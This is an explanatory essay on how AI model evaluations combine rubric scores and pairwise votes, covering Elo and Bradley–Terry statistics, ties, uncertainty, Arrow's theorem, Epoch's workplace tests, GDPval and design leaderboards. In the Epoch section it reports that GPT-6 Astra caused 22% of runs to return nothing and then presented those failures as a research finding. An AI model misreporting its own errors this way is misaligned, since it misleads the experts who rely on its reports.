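Such uniform results could mean that some agents are better at everything, but they could also come from bias in the judge. GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the top-scoring author, and another OpenAI model came second. Self-preference would raise an agent's scores on every part, and a halo effect would make the parts agree more than they should. In FigmaEval, which had three judges and different tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 came first. Ouyang and colleagues leave human checks and independent judges to future work, so the order at the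 top is provisional.

The total also depends on how the rubric classifies a fault. One task asked for a teaching animation of three standing waves. In Kimi K3's version, the markers meant to follow the curves all moved at the same rate, although the second and third curves moved two and three times as fast as the first. The requirement checks missed this, so the animation kept all 50 requirement points, and the judge penalised the fault under visuals. A physics teacher would probably have called it a correctness error.

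### When the rule changes the ranking

The choice of rule matters most when the criteria conflict. *E2A-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models read share-price charts, scores each model on how often it commits to buying or selling, how well the chart supports its claims, whether its advice follows from its reasoning, and whether its confidence fits the evidence. Gemma-4-E2B-It nearly always recommended holding the share, so it got 6.4% on the first measure but 85.5%, 98.4% and 95.2% on the others. Multiplying the four scores gives 5.1% and ranks it 19th of 20 models, while averaging them gives 71.4% and ranks it sixth.

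One way to compare models without choosing weights is to count one as better than another only if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. By this rule, 16 of the 20 models in E2A-Bench are unbeaten, and only about 2% of pairs have a winner.

Other researchers have found that the rule for combining scores makes little difference. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed and found that neither new weights nor a hierarchy of criteria consistently improved the results. It concludes that the design of the criteria matters more. Farzi and Dietz (2025), in *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, had a language model grade search results on four criteria. They then either asked the model for an overall grade or added up the four grades and applied cut-offs. On their main dataset, the resulting rankings of search systems had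 correlations of 0.994 and 0.990 with the ranking based on human grades. The four criteria were strongly correlated, which limited how much the two methods' results could differ.

Two benchmarks can also disagree when they use the same scoring rule. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compared the rankings of eight submissions that appear on both GSO and SWE-fficiency, two benchmarks for making code faster. The official rankings disagreed on the order of 9 of the 28 pairs of submissions. Replacing GSO's gate with SWE-fficiency's harmonic-mean rule raised that number to 11. Even with a shared rule, the benchmarks still use different tasks.

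### A profile or a total

An evaluator can also publish a profile, which lists the grade on each criterion separately. Wang and colleagues support this with the example of a scientific poster, which must preserve the paper's content, fit the page and explain the work clearly. Each requirement needs a different kind of evidence, so a single score can't establish that the poster is ready to use.

A profile also serves people who want different things. In VAHBench, the agent Codex averaged 0.62 for quality and 0.14 for completeness, while Claude Code averaged 0.51 and 0.81. Their totals of 8.5 and 47.9 are reasonable for someone who needs a finished series. A film editor looking for a few good clips might prefer Codex, but couldn't tell that from the totals.

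The usual argument for a single score is that someone still has to choose. A school that wants one lift simulator has to pick one, and none of the three models beats another on every criterion. Given only separate grades, readers may average them, which gives the criteria equal weights without the readers having thought about it. A developer who needs a program to pick the best of 1,000 attempts also needs a rule for ranking them. And the evaluator, who has seen the pages and written the anchors, probably knows better than most readers how serious a 2 for correctness is.

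This shows that somebody must combine the grades, but not that the evaluator should. The evaluator knows what the grades mean but not what the page is for. A museum might want the glass tower for a display where nobody presses the buttons, while an engineering class needs the lift that works.

The evaluator can set gates for faults that hardly any user would accept, such as a lift that never moves, and publish the remaining grades with the weights at which the winner changes, so that users can apply their own weights. For the lift simulators, model A wins if correctness has less than 43% of the weight, model C wins between 43% and 50%, and model B wins above 50%. An evaluator who also publishes a total should choose the rule for calculating it before seeing any grades, because afterwards it is easy to find a reasonable-sounding rule that makes a favourite win.

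## Comparing models from their grades

An evaluator who has graded many outputs can compare the models that produced them by averaging absolute ratings or by counting wins in pairwise comparisons. The two methods can rank the same models in opposite orders.

In *From Prompt to Product*, Ortiz, Hill and colleagues (2025) tested three tools that build web applications from a written request: Replit, Bolt and Firebase Studio. Each tool built one application for each of 96 prompts. Participants did the same small task, such as adding a medicine to a schedule, in two applications made for the same prompt, one after the other. They rated each application straight after using it, then saw the two side by side and said which they preferred. After removing inattentive participants, the team had 205 people and 1,071 comparisons in which both applications had appeared on screen.

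| Tool | Ease of use, rated alone (1–5) | Comparisons won on ease of use |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | 3.85 | 26.0% |
| Bolt | 3.81 | 31.7% |
| Firebase Studio | 3.68 | 42.5% |

The order is exactly reversed. (The percentages don't add up to 100 because each is a share of that tool's own comparisons, and many comparisons ended with no preference.)

### Why the two methods disagreed

Ortiz and colleagues think people struggle to rate an application without anything to compare it to, and conclude that side-by-side comparison is the only reliable method. The greater sensitivity of side-by-side comparison could explain why a small difference became clear, but not why it reversed.

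The reversal may be partly chance. Firebase scored 0.13 points lower than Bolt (p = 0.029), which was the only significant result among the four differences from Bolt that the team reported for ratings made without a comparison. It would not be significant after a standard correction for four tests. The ratings are therefore consistent with the three tools being about equally easy to use, in which case only the comparisons showed a difference between them.

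The questions also differed. After using one application, participants answered "How easy or difficult was this task?" After using both, they said which was easier to use "overall". An application could make adding a medicine awkward but still be easier to navigate than the other.

Looks may have influenced the answers about ease through a halo effect. Firebase also won most often on visual appeal, and the published survey lists the questions about looks before the one about ease. If participants answered in that order, they chose the more attractive application just before deciding which was easier.

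Finally, the samples differed, though this probably matters less. The ratings cover 2,953 viewings of a working application, while the comparisons cover about 2,142, because a working application dropped out whenever its opponent failed to load. Firebase had 918 rated viewings, and about 670 of them led to a comparison. For Firebase to even match Bolt's 3.81 in those 670, its other 248 viewings would have had to average about 3.3, and nothing suggests that they were so much worse.

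The most likely explanation is that the tools differed little on the set task and that people preferred Firebase for broader reasons, including its looks. Asking the same question at both stages would test this. Most of the researchers work for Quome, which funded the study and hosted the applications. The paper's appendix mentions applications that Quome's own system generated, but the published comparison leaves them out.

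### The Bradley–Terry model and the Elo scale

A raw win rate depends on the opponents, since a model that met only weak ones will have a high rate. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, allows for this by giving each competitor i a strength θᵢ. The probability that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(θᵢ − θⱼ)])

The difference θᵢ − θⱼ is therefore the log-odds that model i beats model j. If one model beats another 70 times in 100, the odds are 70/30, or 2.33, and their natural logarithm is 0.85.

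The Elo scale, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, uses the same curve. Multiplying a log-odds gap by 400/ln 10, or about 173.7, converts it to Elo points, so winning 70 times in 100 corresponds to a gap of about 147 points.

| Wins in 100 | Log-odds gap | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 55 | 0.20 | 35 |
| 60 | 0.41 | 70 |
| 70 | 0.85 | 147 |
| 80 | 1.39 | 241 |
| 90 | 2.20 | 382 |

Only gaps have a meaning. Adding 500 points to every competitor would leave all the predictions the same.

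Suppose people vote on which lift simulator looks best, with 100 votes for each pair of models. Model A beats model C 70–30, C beats B 60–40, and A beats B 70–30. No set of strengths reproduces all three results, because the first two imply that A should beat B about 78 times in 100. A program instead finds the strengths at which each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number, which is 140 for A, 90 for C and 70 for B. The resulting strengths are 0 Elo points for B, 49 for C and 172 for A. They predict that A beats C 67% of the time, C beats B 57% and A beats B 73%. Each prediction differs from the actual result by three percentage points, but the totals match (67 + 73 = 140 wins for A).

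Some leaderboards update Elo ratings after every vote instead of fitting all the votes together. According to Contra's *Methodology*, which describes an earlier arena for AI designs, every model began at 1500 and the update factor K was 32. After each vote, the rule is

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Two new models each have an expected result of 0.5, so the winner of their first meeting rises to 1516 and the loser falls to 1484. If the loser wins the rematch, it gains 17.5 points, because it was the underdog, and finishes at 1501.5 against 1498.5. The models have one win each, but the more recent winner is ahead. Sequential updates suit chess players, whose strength changes. A fixed model doesn't improve between votes, so it makes more sense to fit all the votes at once.

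Contra's arena also shows why raw win rates can mislead. It ran four-model tournaments in which first-round winners played each other and losers played each other, so strong models faced harder opponents as they advanced.

### One ranking per criterion

The simplest way to keep criteria apart is to ask a separate question about each and fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each set of answers. Ortiz and colleagues did this for four questions. The table gives the share of comparisons each tool won, with the last two columns calculated from the published figures.

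| Question | Firebase | Bolt | Replit | No preference | Elo gap, first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of use | 42.5% | 31.7% | 26.0% | 34% | 47 |
| Trust | 41.2% | 29.2% | 22.7% | 39% | 62 |
| Visual appeal | 45.5% | 36.8% | 28.9% | 27% | 50 |
| Visual style suits the task | 45.1% | 33.9% | 28.9% | 29% | 47 |

The tools rank in the same order on all four questions. Firebase may have been best at everything, or participants may have formed one preference and given it as their answer to every question. The order of the lift simulators would change between criteria, with A first on aesthetics and B first on correctness.

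The same Elo gap can represent different amounts of quality on different criteria. A gap shows how consistently raters prefer the same model, which depends on how much they agree as well as on how different the artefacts are. Designers agree only slightly about colour harmony, for example, so even a model with much better colours might lead by only 30 points. On correctness, a tiny fault that every rater notices could produce a gap of 400. Averaging Elo scores across criteria therefore gives more weight to the criteria on which raters agree, whether or not those matter more.

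### Ties

In the comparisons of ease, about a third of the answers were "no preference", so how ties are counted can change the scores considerably. Suppose model A's page wins 40 comparisons against model B's, loses 20 and ties 40.

Suppose one model wins 40 of 100 comparisons, loses 20 and ties 40. Dropping the ties gives it 40 wins in 60, a lead of about 120 Elo points. Counting each tie as half a win for both models gives it 60 wins in 100, a lead of about 70 points. Neither figure is wrong, but readers need to know which method the evaluator used.

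A third method is to model the ties. In an extension of the Bradley–Terry model that Roger Davidson published in 1970, the chances of a win for i, a win for j and a tie are in the proportions

πᵢ : πⱼ : ν√(πᵢπⱼ)

where π is exp(θ) and ν shows how readily people call a tie. In the example, πᵢ/πⱼ is 40/20 = 2, which again gives a gap of 120 points, and ν is 1.41. The tied votes are now part of the data, and the formula makes ties likelier between competitors of similar strength, as one would expect. It can't distinguish "both are excellent" from "both are useless", though, so a survey should offer those as separate answers.

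### Adjusting for presentation style

People voting on one quality may respond to another that is easier to see. *Launch HN*, an August 2025 announcement by Design Arena founder grace77, describes votes on AI-made visuals as a simple choice between like and dislike. In the comments, one person objects that the best-looking entry often beats the one that followed the prompt. In one case, the prompt asked for a website in the brutalist style, which is deliberately stark, and the winner used bright magenta and yellow. Another commenter reports the opposite, that people choose the image that better follows the prompt, whatever instructions they are given. The founders plan to earn money by testing new versions of companies' products, so they have a commercial reason to present quick votes as a good measure.

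Evaluators can adjust for a visible feature by adding it to the Bradley–Terry equation:

log-odds that i beats j = θᵢ − θⱼ + β(xᵢ − xⱼ)

Here x records the feature, for example 1 if a page opens with an animation and 0 if it doesn't, and β is the advantage the feature brings. Suppose β is 0.3 and model A's animated pages beat model C's static pages 70% of the time, which is a log-odds gap of 0.85. The adjusted gap is 0.55, or 95 Elo points, so A would win about 63% of the time if both pages opened with an animation or neither did. LMArena, a public site where people vote between chatbots' answers, publishes a ranking adjusted in this way for length and formatting.

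The program can estimate β only if the feature varies within models. If model A always animates its pages and model C never does, no calculation can separate the appeal of animation from everything else that makes A's pages popular.

Whether to subtract a feature's effect on votes depends on the criterion, even when the effect is well estimated. The case for subtracting is strong for correctness, since an opening animation has no bearing on whether a lift answers calls. For aesthetics, the animation may be part of what people rightly admire, and subtracting its effect would remove some of the quality the vote was meant to measure. Length falls in between, because longer answers may win by being thorough or by looking thorough, and a regression on length treats the two alike. It is therefore safer to publish both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings and to name the features used in the adjustment.

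### How uncertain a ranking is

The votes on one prompt are not independent. If model A misreads a prompt and builds an escalator, it will lose nearly all the votes on that prompt, and the twentieth loss adds little information beyond the first.

Suppose A wins 60% of 600 votes against B, with 20 votes on each of 30 prompts. If all the votes were independent, the standard error would be 2 percentage points and the 95% interval would run from 56% to 64%. At the other extreme, all 20 votes on a prompt always agree. There are then really only 30 results, the standard error is 8.9 points, and the interval runs from about 42% to 78%, so B might be the better model. For cases in between, a rough formula multiplies the standard error by

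√[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the number of votes per prompt and ρ is the correlation between votes on the same prompt. With a ρ of only 0.2, the standard error more than doubles, to 4.4 points.

An evaluator can allow for this without knowing ρ by resampling whole prompts, a version of the statistical method called the bootstrap.

1. Draw 30 prompts at random from the 30, allowing repeats, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
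2. Keep every vote on each drawn prompt, and count them twice if the prompt was drawn twice.
3. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to these votes and record the scores and ranks.
4. Repeat a thousand times, and report the range that holds the middle 95% of each model's scores.

The records also show how often each model came first. Reporting "first in 58% of resamples" is more useful than reporting only that a model came first. Raters who cast many votes create a similar problem, which an evaluator can address by resampling raters too. Neither method captures how much a model's output varies by chance if each model made only one artefact per prompt, as in the study by Ortiz and colleagues.

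Resampling measures how much a ranking varies by chance. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for the few votes whose removal would change a ranking most. On Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then called, removing such votes, just 0.003% of the total, changed which model ranked first. A ranking based on the question set MT-Bench was more robust, perhaps because experts voted and the questions were carefully written.

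The first result is less serious than it sounds, because the researchers chose the most damaging votes, and random mistakes would rarely fall on exactly those. When two models are almost tied, a few votes will decide which is ahead in any system. But people read first place as an achievement and companies advertise it, and on a public site a few careless or dishonest voters could be enough to decide which model gets it.

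### Cycles

Comparing models by which is better on most criteria doesn't always produce a ranking. It does for the lift simulators, but suppose the same models build an escalator simulator and get these grades.

| Model | Aesthetics | Correctness | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Model A beats B on aesthetics and complexity, B beats C on aesthetics and correctness, and C beats A on correctness and complexity. So whichever model's page a user picks, another model's page is better on two of the three criteria.

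The Bradley–Terry model can't represent this cycle. If every voter prefers the output that wins on most criteria, each of the three AI models wins half its votes. Bradley–Terry therefore gives them equal strengths and predicts an even split between each pair, even though all the votes in each pair go to the same model. Comparing the predicted and actual results for each pair would reveal the problem, but readers can't do that with a leaderboard that publishes only one score per model.

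### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings avoids such difficulties entirely. He was writing about voters, but his proof also applies to criteria. Suppose we rank at least three pages on each of a finite number of criteria. We want a rule that always combines these rankings into a complete and consistent overall ranking, without cycles, and that meets four conditions.

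1. The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
2. If every criterion ranks one page above another, so does the overall ranking.
3. The overall order of any two pages depends only on how the criteria order those two, and not on any third page. This is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
4. No single criterion dictates the result whatever the others show.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule that always gives a ranking meets all four. Counting which page wins on most criteria meets all four but, as in the escalator example, doesn't always give a ranking. Strict priority for correctness gives a ranking but, unless there are ties, makes correctness a dictator.

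Averaging the grades avoids the cycle and puts C first with 4.0, ahead of A and B with 3.67 each. It violates the third condition as Arrow stated it, because it uses the size of each difference as well as its direction. For the original lift simulators, model A's grades of 5, 2 and 5 average 4.0, and model B's grades of 3, 5 and 2 average 3.33. If A's grades were 4, 2 and 3, the two pages would still rank the same on every criterion, but A's average would be 3.0, below B's.

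This is a reasonable condition to give up, since a page that barely wins on two criteria and fails badly on the third shouldn't always come first. Averaging also keeps a weaker form of independence, because the order of A and B depends only on their grades, though this is easy to lose, for example by standardising the grades. But the evaluator now has to say how much correctness a point of aesthetics is worth, which rankings alone never required.

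The order of two models in a Bradley–Terry ranking can also change when the leaderboard's owner adds or removes a weak competitor. Suppose A beats B 52–48. A third model, C, is then added, and A beats it 60–40 while B beats it 70–30. With 100 votes for each pair, the ranking follows total wins, so B moves ahead of A by 118 to 112, although the votes between A and B haven't changed.

### Ranking and meeting a standard

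A ranking doesn't show whether any of the models is good enough. A model that wins 90% of its comparisons may still build unusable lifts, if the other models build worse ones. To find out, an evaluator needs a standard that doesn't depend on the other models.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses its own staff's work as the standard. *How close is AI to taking my job*, an early version of this approach, counts a task as completed only if its author would want to use the result in practice. In one task, an AI browser had to move an article from Google Docs to two websites. It transferred some of the text to one of them but handled the footnotes badly. The attempt received no credit, though a scheme that allowed partial credit would have given it some.

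In October 2026, Epoch widened the test to six models and 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design and research planning. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) explains that each model got its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt without help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the rubric items that employees would have to meet. Epoch could hand over a task only if a model met all of these items.

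Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean a model is nearly two-thirds of the way to automation, since the items it meets may be the easy ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low in a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was studying. An expert who trusted the report would have drawn a false conclusion, no matter how many other items the report met.

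Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard on any task, even though two of them top Epoch's index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65% when graded by hand, although the two are nearly level on the index. Two Claude models did reach the level Epoch expects of a contractor in analysing a data centre, so the verdict also depends on whether the standard is an employee's work or a contractor's.

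The October results showed the reverse, with GPT-6 Astra leading Fable 5.1 on the index by 169 to 166 but tying with it on Epoch's tasks. Small differences on a broad index evidently don't predict differences in a particular workplace well. The 17-point gap is also uncertain, because it rests on only 11 tasks. If the gap typically varies by 25 points from task to task, its standard error would be about 7.5 points. Chance would then be unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the true gap could easily be 5 points or 30.

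The finding that "none met the standard" also partly results from how Epoch chooses tasks. Before publishing the October results, the team removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If the team removes tasks once models can do them, models will always fall short on the ones that remain. A count of the tasks removed so far would be a useful second measure of progress.

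Epoch doesn't sell the models it tests, though OpenAI has paid it to write mathematics problems for another benchmark. Its staff were also grading models that could replace them. They know best what their work requires, but they may prefer their own habits, such as a house style for charts, to equally good alternatives.

### Comparisons with professionals

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, uses pairwise comparison to measure models against human professionals. Its tasks come from 44 occupations in the sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Experts in each occupation compare a model's work with a professional's work on the same task, without being told which is which. They judge which is better, or whether the two are equally good.

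In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best: graders judged 47.6% of its work as good as or better than the professional's. OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, so a competitor's lead makes the benchmark more credible. OpenAI also reported that Opus 4.1 stood out for aesthetics, such as slide layout, and its own GPT-5 for accuracy. A client who cared mainly about accuracy might therefore have chosen GPT-5, despite Opus's higher overall rate.

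The headline rate counts ties as successes, so a model can score above 50% and still lose to the professional more often than it wins. For example, a model that wins 30 comparisons, ties 30 and loses 40 has a rate of 60%. The rate also ignores how bad the losses are. An accountant whose reports are slightly better than a colleague's half the time and disastrously wrong the other half would have a rate of 50%.

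The choice of tasks also limits what the result shows. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval and two similar benchmarks, including the Remote Labor Index, for Epoch. They expect progress on these benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained, whereas much of a job is working out what the task is, so high scores would not show that AI can do the whole job.

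Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GDPval picks its fields by their share of the economy. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, has a rival benchmark that leaves out fields such as government and real estate and concentrates on those where they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on this benchmark, though they rate it poorly at software engineering. It trailed Fable 5.2 by 17 points on Epoch's tasks. Each selection of tasks is defensible for some readers, and SemiAnalysis has a reason to prefer its own, but the best model for valuable work depends on which work is meant.

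### Human designs on a leaderboard

A leaderboard can also rank people alongside models. Design Arena's founders tried this in 2025 but put it aside because, as grace77 wrote, models were still so bad at design that beating them was "trivial" for a human.

Contra Labs' *Frontier Design Benchmark* (2026) shows how much had changed by November 2026. It uses 33 briefs from clients on Contra's freelance marketplace. For each brief, 68 professional designers chose between pairs of designs without knowing who had made them, casting 4,311 votes in total. One entry, "Human golden", is a set of human designs that serves as the standard for the models. These are the top five of the 17 entries.

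| Entry | Elo | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gestalt (undisclosed system) | 1931 | 90% | 86–92% |
| Human golden | 1739 | 74% | 71–78% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1713 | 73% | 69–76% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1691 | 73% | 69–76% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1668 | 70% | 66–74% |

The human designs lead Fable 5.2 by 26 points, so they would win about 54 of 100 direct contests, and the intervals for their win rates overlap. Gestalt is far ahead, with a predicted win rate of 75% against the human designs. Contra Labs lists it as a "stealth" entry, and its makers haven't said how it works, including how much people contribute, so its lead is weak evidence of what models can do alone.

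Win rates and Elo scores rank three models in the middle of the table in opposite orders. Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Prime won 39%, 40% and 41% of their comparisons, but their Elo scores are 1434, 1415 and 1403. Qwen probably faced stronger opponents.

The intervals are probably too narrow. With 4,311 votes, each entry took part in about 500 comparisons. If those votes were independent, a win rate of 74% would have an interval of roughly 70% to 78%, which is almost exactly the published one. So the calculation apparently doesn't account for there being only 33 briefs. If the human designs' chance of winning varied from brief to brief with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the interval for briefs in general would be about twice as wide. The order of second, third and fourth place would then be even less certain than it looks.

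Contra has competing interests in the results. It earns money from a marketplace for human freelancers, so it benefits if their work ranks above well-known models. But it also invites AI companies to become partners, and they will want a benchmark on which models improve. The voters come from Contra's network too, and may share tastes with the people who made the human designs. Clients, who would pay for the work, might vote differently.
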